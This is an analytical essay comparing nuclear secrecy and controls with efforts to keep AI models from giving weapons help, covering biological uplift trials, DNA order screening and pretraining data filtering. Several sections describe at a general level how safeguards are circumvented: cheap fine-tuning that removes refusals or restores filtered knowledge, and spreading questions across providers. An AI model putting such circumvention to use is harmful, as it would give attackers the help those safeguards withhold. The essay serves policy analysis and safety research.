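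Skills also become easier to acquire over time. Dennis writes that in the 1930s, laboratories that wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, usually had to hire someone who had trained with its inventor. Today a company can buy an advanced accelerator for its factory. Dennis therefore calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper.

Efforts to stop skill from spreading have sometimes focused on the wrong people. The United States feared that Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills to governments seeking a bomb, so it funded other work for them. There was no mass exodus, even though the job programmes made slow progress. Carrigan finds that countries with successful nuclear programmes have almost always relied on their own scientists and sent some of them abroad to learn. South Africa sent five laboratory heads to train at an American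 national laboratory. Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers by 2003, while American officials were watching for Russians who might leave.

Her rule has exceptions. Dennis cites evidence that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach a specialised technique. But the general pattern suggests dangerous skills often spread through ordinary education, which is much harder to restrict than a weapons laboratory.

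### The countries that chose not to

Japan could build nuclear weapons but has chosen not to. It has advanced industry, excellent physicists and tonnes of separated plutonium, so neither scarce material nor secrecy explains why it has no bomb.

Robichaud argues in an Asterisk essay that only nine countries have the bomb mainly because others chose to go without it. A dozen countries seriously considered or pursued one from the 1950s onwards, including Sweden, Canada and Australia. In 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, listed eight that might acquire one within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them did, though India and South Africa took more than ten years, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more candidates. Since then only Pakistan, North Korea and South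 Africa have built a bomb.

The forecasters had assumed that any country able to make nuclear weapons would do so, overlooking the reasons a government might refuse. Many American allies accepted Washington's protection instead, and the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' nuclear ambitions. A country that went ahead could expect sanctions or even an air strike, like the one Israel used to destroy an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Robichaud thinks the growing belief that respectable countries do not acquire nuclear weapons may have mattered more than any of these.

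The controls still mattered. Export rules and inspections made a bomb slower, more expensive and riskier to build, and each government weighed that delay, expense and risk in its decision. More governments might have wanted a bomb if they could have bought one cheaply and in secret. The history of these countries therefore does not show how much of their restraint came from controls and how much from a lack of interest.

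This uncertainty makes the nuclear record a poor guide to how well controls would work against anyone determined to get a weapon, as Pakistan and North Korea were.

### What stopped terrorists

Terrorists have little to fear from sanctions, so their main barriers have been the difficulty of getting fissile material and a lack of the skill to use it.

A few groups have tried to get nuclear weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, had plenty of money and some trained scientists. It looked for weapons in Russia and bought a sheep station in Australia, where its members searched for uranium, though the ore would have been useless without an enrichment plant. In the early 1990s al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in Sudan and was apparently sold a fake. Both attempts failed because the groups could not get usable material, so their skill at designing a bomb never mattered.

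Two failures are not much evidence, and they cannot show whether a group with enough stolen uranium would have built a bomb. Selden, who had a long career in weapons work after the Livermore experiment, thought it "certainly possible" for a group with strong technical skills and a lot of resources. A government trying to prevent this has good reason to guard the material first, because then it does not have to know how skilled the group is.

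Secrecy probably still helped. The Energy Department continues to withhold the list of public works that the Livermore physicists read, although every item on it was available to anyone at the time. Such a list could save a newcomer months of searching. The National Security Archive, which campaigns for declassification and has appealed against some of the redactions, finds it hard to dispute that weapons design deserves special protection.

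### Secrecy without a second barrier

Secrecy has rarely been the only barrier to building a nuclear weapon. Fuchs, Phillips and Morland each exposed or rediscovered something that governments wanted to hide, but anyone who learned it still needed fissile material. The limited harm from these leaks is therefore very weak evidence of what would happen if knowledge were the only thing an attacker lacked.

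Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a one in ten chance of getting the secret knowledge needed to build a weapon and an independent one in a thousand chance of getting the material. Its chance of getting both is one in ten thousand. If the knowledge becomes public, that chance rises to one in a thousand, ten times higher but still small. If the weapon needs no scarce material, the same leak raises the group's chance from one in ten to near certainty.

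This calculation offers a reasonable argument for guarding knowledge more strictly where no scarce material is needed, because each leak does more damage. The same history also offers a reasonable argument that secrecy is bound to fail. The record suggests that secrecy can delay a capable government by years, but it contains no example of a major nuclear secret that stayed secret for good once other people had a strong reason to look for it. A policy that depends on secrecy alone needs a plan for when the secret gets out, which is the point of Toner's adaptation buffer.

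Secrets also tended to escape through the people and institutions trusted with them. Fuchs and Khan both had legitimate access through their jobs, and the Los Alamos library put its report on the shelf by mistake. These cases support Hendrycks and colleagues' focus on leaks by employees. The *Progressive* case also shows that suing an outsider who has worked something out can help confirm it.

In one way, the nuclear precedent supports restrictions on AI more than the long list of leaks suggests. A hosted model can look at a user's attempt and explain what went wrong, which a leaked blueprint cannot do. Livermore took that kind of help so seriously that it would not let its physicists see an expert's face. A developer that refuses such help withholds something closer to an experienced colleague than to a document, and the Soviet and Iranian programmes both lost time because they lacked experienced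 colleagues. Refusal is most useful against someone who already has the materials and the public literature but cannot get the work to succeed.

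## Is knowledge what would-be attackers lack?

Restricting what an AI model will explain prevents an attack only if the attacker has everything else and cannot learn the missing part elsewhere. A microbiologist who already has a pathogen and a laboratory may not need the model's help. How much a restriction protects people therefore depends on what attackers lack, which varies by type of weapon.

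### What each kind of attack requires

| Attack | Material | Equipment | Skill | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Scarce and guarded | Plants that make the material are out of terrorists' reach | High, but lower for a crude device | Principles public, many details secret |
| Chemical | Mostly industrial chemicals, some of them controlled | Chemical plant, for large amounts | High, especially for large amounts | Largely public |
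| Biological | Rare in some cases, but able to multiply | Common in research laboratories | Disputed | Largely public |
| Cyber | None | Computers | Until recently the main barrier | Unrepaired flaws, which attackers have to find |

Nuclear controls can focus on fissile material because terrorists need it and cannot make it. Chemical weapons are an intermediate case, because a large attack requires a large amount of material, but industry needs many of the same ingredients.

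Living material is much harder to control by quantity than fissile material. If a bacterium divided every half hour and never ran out of food, one cell would become 2⁴⁸ cells in a day, or about 280 trillion. No real culture keeps this up, but a "significant quantity" of a pathogen would still make little sense, because a few living cells may be enough to start a culture, whereas a few grams of plutonium are too little for a bomb. Stocktaking doesn't help much either, since a missing sample may leave no measurable shortfall.

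A few pathogens are scarce, however. Smallpox no longer circulates, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the virus. Guarding those two stocks is about as close as biology comes to guarding plutonium. But physical security does not stop insiders who have authorised access. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory. He would have had the material, the equipment and decades of experience, so a model's refusal to answer would not have hindered him.

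Hacking needs no material, and an AI model can do the work itself because it takes place on computers, whereas a model that helps with a pathogen can only advise someone who still has to do the lab work. Anthropic's Mythos Preview carried out cyberattacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, so refusing to help a hacker can withhold labour as well as knowledge.

The comparison with uranium is weakest for biology and hacking, where there is so little material to guard that restricting knowledge could matter most, provided attackers lack the kind of knowledge a model can supply. That is a fairly safe assumption for hacking, at least when attackers have no skilled staff, but specialists in biological weapons disagree sharply about whether it holds in their field.

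### Programmes that had the recipe and still struggled

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University thinks most warnings about AI and biological weapons overrate written information. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026) traces similar warnings back to the 1980s. Each new technique since then, including gene editing and made-to-order DNA, has led people to predict that amateurs would soon be able to make biological weapons.

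Her main evidence comes from the Soviet programme. A Russian institute developed an anthrax weapon and sent a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, detailed protocols and samples of the bacterium. The factory's staff had much more than any chatbot could give a terrorist, but still needed five years to produce the weapon. They closed the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the Russian institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the factory's equipment and local conditions took a further three years of experiments. Similar problems arose when production of the Soviet smallpox weapon moved to another site, and in nuclear programmes that worked from copied designs.

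Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that protocols leave out most of what their authors know. Some of the missing knowledge is personal skill that a scientist may not be aware of having, and some belongs to a team and is largely lost when the team breaks up. A covert group struggles to build up either kind because organising to avoid detection hinders learning. She thinks AI advice does not solve the problem, because a novice cannot tell good advice from bad, and even perfect instructions do not give anyone practical skill.

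Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known terrorist group to have struggled to make biological weapons despite having scientific expertise. In the early 1990s the cult tried to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax. Its head of biology had done graduate research at Kyoto University, but none of its biological attacks is known to have hurt anyone. When members sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell, but the strain was a harmless one that vets use in animal vaccines.

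The cult had more success with chemistry. It killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and attacked the Tokyo subway the following year. But the factory it built to make sarin in bulk never worked properly, and the sarin used in the subway was an impure batch that members made in a hurry because they expected a police raid.

The broken-down factory suggests a lack of engineering skill and organisation. Spraying a vaccine strain looks more like a mistake that a well-informed adviser would have caught, and a capable AI model could be that adviser. So ignorance was also part of the barrier in the case most often used to show that skill is the barrier.

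Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites Aum, along with Iraq and the Soviet Union, to show that the mere prospect of an inspection or a raid can make a weapons programme stop work, move its equipment and perhaps destroy some of its stock. She would therefore add on-site inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for checking compliance. She would also help more countries run export controls, which force a covert programme to piece together equipment that may not fit. These remedies are close to the nuclear ones, but she is much warier of regulating AI before anyone has studied what scientists can actually do with it.

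Her evidence is more convincing for attacks with agents that rarely spread between people, such as anthrax, than for attacks with contagious ones. The Soviet factories were trying to make large amounts of a stable product for military use, which involves many steps after growing the organism. Because anthrax rarely spreads between people, an attacker who wants many victims has to produce and spread a lot of it. A contagious disease would spread by itself, so a group trying to start an epidemic could fall far short of Soviet standards and still do terrible harm.

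### How much experience a model can replace

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reply that relying on the tacit knowledge barrier creates a false sense of security. One of their cases is the Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make the explosive for a bomb that killed eight people in Oslo in 2011. They also look at scientists' earlier efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. From these cases they list what a technical project needs to succeed, and argue that a language model can put those things into words.

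They then questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. One of the three, Meta's Llama 3.1, is open-weight, so Meta could not withdraw it.

The Norwegian case shows that one determined amateur can master a difficult procedure without a teacher, but not how many others tried and gave up. Explosives are also easier to work with than biological agents in one respect, because mishandled chemicals do not die or become contaminated by other organisms. Brent and McKelvey assessed whether the models' instructions were correct, but not whether a beginner could follow them in a laboratory.

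Part of the disagreement comes from using “tacit knowledge” as a single term for very different skills. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) sort these skills by how long they take to learn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent engineered pandemics. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques, such as measuring tiny volumes of liquid, in days with a supervisor or weeks without one. Learning to run a whole procedure in the right order or to spot common faults takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new equipment takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years.

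Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would probably accept much of this ranking. Stepnogorsk's staff had no trouble using pipettes, but they lost years to adaptation and unfamiliar failures. The two sides disagree about whether an attacker needs the skills that take longest to learn. Jia and colleagues say that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, which are common. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

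That figure is also hard to reconcile with the view that skill is the main barrier. If so many people have had the basic skills for so long and biological attacks are still extremely rare, the likeliest explanation is that hardly any of them want to kill strangers. AI would then be dangerous mainly because it could give those skills to the few people who do want to.

The newest controlled trial of AI help in a real laboratory found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, a difference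 that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Those first percentages represent only four and five people, so the trial cannot rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Refusals are unlikely to explain the poor result, because the models ran without their safety filters.

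AI helped beginners far more when the whole task was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The often-quoted figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests, based on the two studies, that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would predict this difference.

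A second look at the laboratory trial makes the contrast less clear. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's notebooks and chat transcripts with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND. They focused on a task that required participants to choose pieces of DNA and then join them. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made it look as though the rest had failed for lack of manual skill.

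But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had a workable plan for their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, which is roughly double the earlier rate. The models had frequently given wrong advice, and the 2026 models that the team tried no longer made several of the same mistakes. Nobody can know whether the people with bad plans would have succeeded with good ones. Still, developers are steadily reducing bad advice, whereas a shortage of practical skill might last much longer. A trial of models from mid-2025 is therefore a poor guide to what a beginner could do with the best models of December 2026.

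Some of the help beginners need is outside any AI company's control. Participants in both groups of the trial named YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show a movement that is hard to describe, which fits Revill and Jefferson's view that information technology has partly eroded tacit knowledge.

Automation may further reduce the skill an attacker needs. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the instruments. Users need less skill, but people still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some of its breakdowns. It has worked only with DNA and similar molecules, never with living cells. If companies begin to sell such services, the operators could check customers much as DNA suppliers do.

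Better laboratory skills would not lead to a proportional increase in attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. That increase would be very serious, but it is smaller than the gain in novices' success, perhaps because forecasters expected other barriers, such as equipment and motive, to keep stopping most people.

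### Checking orders for DNA

Biology has one control that resembles guarding a material. A laboratory that needs a particular stretch of DNA usually sends the sequence to a company, which builds the molecule. These companies can refuse to make DNA from dangerous organisms, whether the customer learned what to order from a textbook, a colleague or an AI model. Such screening would therefore still offer protection after a dangerous capability had appeared in an open-weight model.

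DNA suppliers first screen the order, using software that compares the sequence with a database of known organisms and looks for "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Under the American framework of 2024, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers had to flag an order if its best match, either as DNA or as the protein the DNA encodes, was a sequence from an agent that the government regulates. Looking for the best match reduces false alarms, because harmless organisms share many genes with their dangerous relatives.

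The supplier next verifies who the customer is and where they work. If the software has flagged the order, a specialist examines it and asks what the DNA is for. A vaccine researcher, for example, may have a legitimate use for it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the supplier can refuse the order and report it.

A DNA supplier has an easier job than an AI company in one respect, because an order specifies an exact physical product that software can compare with a list, and there is no such list for questions about virology. Both companies still have to rely on knowing their customers, and both DNA screening and model safeguards have known gaps.

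Many DNA suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for years. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, agree to check both orders and customers. The group has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity to make synthetic DNA. The share of suppliers that take part could be much lower, because small companies add little to capacity, and even a small company can fill a dangerous order.

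Responsible suppliers also bear a cost that their competitors can avoid, which is one reason major American DNA companies have endorsed a legal requirement. In June 2026, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for one in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

The American government has so far relied on its power as a funder. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the earlier rules, which required scientists with federal life-science grants to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 an executive order required agencies to revise or replace those rules. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, more than a year late, and it takes full effect in October 2027.

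*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the new policy's requirements. Recipients of federal life-science money will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, with software that the standards institute NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The older framework let suppliers vouch for themselves, but NIST will now test them.

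The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Like open-weight models, they pose a problem because the work no longer passes through a supplier. Under the new rules, the machine must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST checks. The supplier therefore keeps control after the sale, which would be very difficult with a downloaded model.

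An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy does not apply to laboratories, companies and individuals without federal money. Two bipartisan bills in Congress would extend screening. NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law that covers every supplier in the American market, whoever the customer is.

British guidance on synthetic nucleic acids, published in October 2024, asks suppliers and buyers to screen but does not require them to. The Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would require screening, but only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules may spread screening further than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers that want American customers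 would have to comply. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also began as an arrangement among exporters, without a new treaty.

Even universal screening would cover only attackers who need to order DNA. It would not have stopped the anthrax letters, and it cannot make up for weak security at a laboratory that already holds a pathogen. Governments are also investing in the defences that advocates of an adaptation buffer call for. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces up to £300 million in British government funding and company commitments for one such effort.

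### What terrorists are likely to choose

Most terrorists have never tried to make a biological weapon. They have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*. A group that can get guns or drive a lorry into a crowd has little reason to spend years on a pathogen that may not work. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* forecasts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

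This record is good evidence about what the typical terrorist will do. It is less reassuring about rare groups like Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted weapons of mass destruction enough to keep trying after repeated failures. Terrorists who now prefer cheap and reliable methods could also choose differently if AI made an exotic weapon cheaper and more reliable, which is what advocates of restriction fear.

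The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) treats such an attack as a credible possibility. In a pre-mortem, analysts imagine that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to the causes. Stephen Casper and colleagues consider cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and look for the causes in mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments throughout a model's life. They finish with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first attack may happen.

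Testable predictions are useful in this field, which has had to rely on evidence from old weapons programmes and laboratory trials. If someone carries out an attack with a model's help, investigators may recover the attacker's conversations with it, especially if the model was hosted. The attacker's questions would show what they had been unable to do alone better than any trial with volunteers could.

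## Can dangerous knowledge be withheld when its parts are public?

The guards at a uranium store and the filters on a hosted AI model both sometimes fail. A small failure matters less at the store, because a bomb needs a minimum amount of material and a thief who gets less than that can't build one. But someone who gets a correct answer from one AI model has it even if every other model refuses to give it.

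### Adding up small leaks

Suppose, as an illustration, that ten stores each hold 25 kg of uranium-235, one significant quantity, and that a thief takes 1% from each. The thief now has 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 kg, a tenth of a significant quantity. Suppose also that ten AI providers each refuse 99% of requests for a dangerous piece of knowledge, and that someone asks each provider once. If the refusals are independent, the chance that at least one provider answers is

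1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

or 9.6%. Both results are close to a tenth, but a tenth of the material is no use to anyone. If a hundred people go round the ten providers, nine or ten of them will probably come away with the whole answer, and each can copy it for friends. The providers will find nothing missing afterwards.

One careless provider also does more damage than one careless store. If one store loses half its stock and the other nine lose 1% each, the thief has 14.75 kg, which is still too little. If one provider refuses only half of such requests and the other nine refuse 99%, the chance of getting an answer somewhere rises to 54%. But a store that loses all its stock supplies a significant quantity by itself.

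Developers acknowledge this dependence on each other. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that some of its protections will reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provide similar ones. Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Since February, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separated what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because the company fears that the developers with the weakest protections would otherwise set the pace of development.

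In practice, refusals by different providers are not independent, because developers use similar training methods and their models may have similar weaknesses. In the extreme case, either all ten providers answer a given request or none do. An attacker refused by one provider then gains nothing by asking the other nine, so the chance of getting an answer stays at 1%. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can use it with any provider, and fixing the fault at one provider protects nobody until the other nine fix it too.

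Failed attempts can also have consequences. Suppose that each refusal carries a 20% chance that the provider reports the person and the police step in before the next request. A request then fails without consequences with probability 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, and the chance of getting an answer from one of the ten is

0.01 × (1 − 0.792¹⁰) / (1 − 0.792) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3%, less than half the earlier figure. In 86% of cases the police end the search first. Bans achieve much less than reports, because a person whom one provider has banned can go to the next unless the providers share names. Neither measure works on someone who runs an open-weight model at home or reads in a library.

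### Harmless parts of a dangerous whole

Dangerous knowledge is more often a collection of facts than a single answer, and most of those facts are harmless on their own and already in print. The Princeton student John Aristotle Phillips and the physicists of the Nth Country Experiment designed their bombs from facts of this kind. American officials invoke a "mosaic" theory when they withhold documents that would be harmless individually but could be harmful together.

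Privacy lawyers face a similar difficulty. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls a harm "compositional" when each act passes review on its own but the chain of acts injures someone. *SEAM* (2026), a study of AI agents, confirmed that a series of steps can do harm that no single step reveals.

A provider that judges one request at a time has no good way to withhold dangerous knowledge whose parts are public. Many people ask how to keep cells alive in a dish, and nearly all of them are students or researchers. If 10,000 innocent people ask for every attacker who does, blocking the question denies all of them a useful answer in order to withhold it from one attacker, who can find it in a textbook. If the provider answers the question and judges later ones the same way, it may end up supplying every part.

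But the need for several parts also helps the defender. Suppose a project depends on six facts and an attacker has an independent 70% chance of finding and understanding each. The chance of getting all six is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If providers can cut the chance for one fact to 10%, the overall chance falls below 2%. They can therefore answer most questions and concentrate on restricting a part that is essential to the attacker, hard to find elsewhere and needed by few innocent people. Fissile material is such a part for nuclear weapons. Biology may not have an equivalent, and providers that refuse to discuss a particular fact also risk drawing attention to its importance, as the lawsuit against *The Progressive* did.

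Providers can also examine all of a customer's questions together, but they see only the questions that the customer put to them. In the hard cases in *Beyond Disclosure*, no single company holds all the pieces. AI providers could pool their records to find people who spread their questions across providers. But this would combine personal information that customers had given to separate companies for separate purposes, which is how compositional privacy harms begin. Sharing only the details of accounts already under suspicion would be less intrusive, but it would miss anyone whose questions all looked innocent.

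Sorting users by trust avoids some of these difficulties, because a trusted virologist can ask ordinary questions about virology without proving that each one is harmless. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes one such programme, Rosalind Biodefense, which the company announced in May 2026 to help trusted developers build defences against pandemics.

### What a model adds to a library

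Even when every part is public, a model's refusal can still withhold help in finding and using the parts. A good library has always contained far more than most readers could use. Someone new to a subject doesn't know which of a thousand papers matters, cannot follow the one that does, and has nobody to ask when the experiment fails. A model can select the paper, explain it in simpler words and help correct the reader's mistakes.

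An early experiment tried to show how dangerous this help might become. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people to find out how someone might obtain the 1918 influenza virus. That virus killed between 50 and 100 million people, but the researchers thought it unlikely to cause a severe pandemic now, because its descendants still circulate and have left most people with some immunity. The participants ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology and had to make their pretended malicious intentions obvious.

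Each participant used two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The ordinary version nearly always refused openly malicious requests, while a version that outside developers had retrained to remove its refusals nearly always tried to help. Within one to three hours, no participant had produced a plan that the researchers judged completely feasible, though one came very close. The models also invented references, and participants wasted a lot of time on them.

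Removing the refusals had cost about $200, compared with an estimated $5 million for the computing to train the original model. But the experiment is poor evidence of how much Llama 2 added to public sources, because participants could also search the web and there was no comparison group with web access alone.

Gopal and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They replied that they had never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere, only that models make it quicker to find and easier for a non-expert to understand, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. This is plausible, and it explains why people use chatbots for things they could look up. But measuring how much difference models make requires a comparison group, which the later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had.

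### Added help as a threshold

Developers' safety policies now define danger partly by how much a model adds to what people could do without it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model in the lowest tier offers minimal advantage over public information and search engines, or only minor help to experts. A model in the second tier gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 would. The highest tier includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's safeguards against these risks focus mainly on biology and chemistry.

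Anthropic sets its first threshold at models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A model crosses a higher threshold, for new weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's example of a baseline for this comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

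The result can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of completing some dangerous task with the tools of 2021, and each of five successive models adds two percentage points. Each model looks like a small step from its predecessor, but the fifth has raised the chance from 1% to 11% since 2021. A fixed baseline shows the cumulative increase, but testing against it gets harder every year. Search engines now write AI summaries, so a comparison group that has "only the internet" may be getting help from a model.

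In deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, Google considers which other models are publicly available, so its baseline can change over time. If some are similarly capable and have few protections, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for one release, but if every developer applied it, they could all use a single careless release to justify weaker protections.

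California took a different approach in SB 53, its 2025 law on the most advanced models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in the legal database AGORA, excludes from "catastrophic risk" any information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook as an existing public source, but not a competitor's chatbot. The phrase "substantially similar form" clearly covers a model that repeats a paragraph from a textbook, but it fits much less well when a model spends an hour working out why someone's experiment failed, even if every fact it mentions is in print.

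### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusals and filters hide knowledge that a model has already learned. Some researchers instead try to keep the model from learning it by removing certain subjects from its training text. If this worked, a developer could publish the model's weights without giving away that knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on biology. They searched every training document for suspicious terms and flagged those that contained enough of them, fewer than one in ten. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

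The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the full text. To avoid writing a test of weapon-making, they asked the models questions about related but harmless biology. On the harder form of the test, in which the models could not compare the possible answers, those trained on the filtered text did no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no decline.

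The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The difference makes sense because a model trained to refuse still contains the knowledge, while a filtered model has to learn it.

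O'Brien and colleagues also showed that filtering has a serious limit. When they gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model used it well. A model that can search the web may therefore find what its developer left out of its training data. They argue that the model probably adds little in such cases, since a person could run the same search, but this underrates how much a model can help by explaining what it finds. Circuit breakers made the models worse at using such passages, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

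Resistance to 10,000 steps is also weaker protection than it sounds. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. Getting the text may cost more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the papers and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to prepare, and that genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. A novice who could choose the right papers would already have some of the expertise the filter is meant to withhold.

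That obstacle disappears when the missing material is already sorted and public. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences instead of ordinary language, leaving out those from viruses. This made the largest models noticeably worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. But the missing sequences came from a public database, and retraining on them restored the ability for about $80, even in the largest model, with 3 billion weights.

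Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents only matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The effect of filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the leading models are far larger than any in these experiments.

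*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) combined filtering with training that suppresses knowledge of a subject. In a model with 1 billion weights, restoring medical knowledge then took more than 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. If the cost of the attack that Maiwald and colleagues priced at under $100 rose by the same factor, it would still be less than about $2,000. That might deter a curious teenager, but it would hardly deter a group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo.

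A capable model might also work out what its developers removed from its training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model then identified the city as Paris, though no training document had said so. Such inferences were unreliable, particularly when a smaller model had to learn something complicated, but better models will probably make them more often. Filtering is therefore likely to work best on facts that nobody could deduce, such as the result of a particular experiment, and worst on conclusions that follow from general science.

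Filtering also works better for some kinds of knowledge than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filters can remove precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness. Skill at finding flaws in software is probably closer to a general tendency, because it depends on understanding ordinary code. A developer could hardly remove it without making the model worse at programming.

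A filtered model's ability to use information it is given may even be an advantage when the model is hosted. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would get full answers, while someone who tricked the model into ignoring its refusals would get much less from it. A thief who copied the weights would not get the database.

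## How quickly does a withheld capability appear elsewhere?

A developer's refusals and filters apply only to its own models. A capability it withholds can still reach an attacker if a rival publishes a model that has it, if someone steals the weights, or if training becomes cheap enough for the attacker to afford. Rivals can catch up sooner through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Depending on the route, a withheld capability can take months or years to appear elsewhere.

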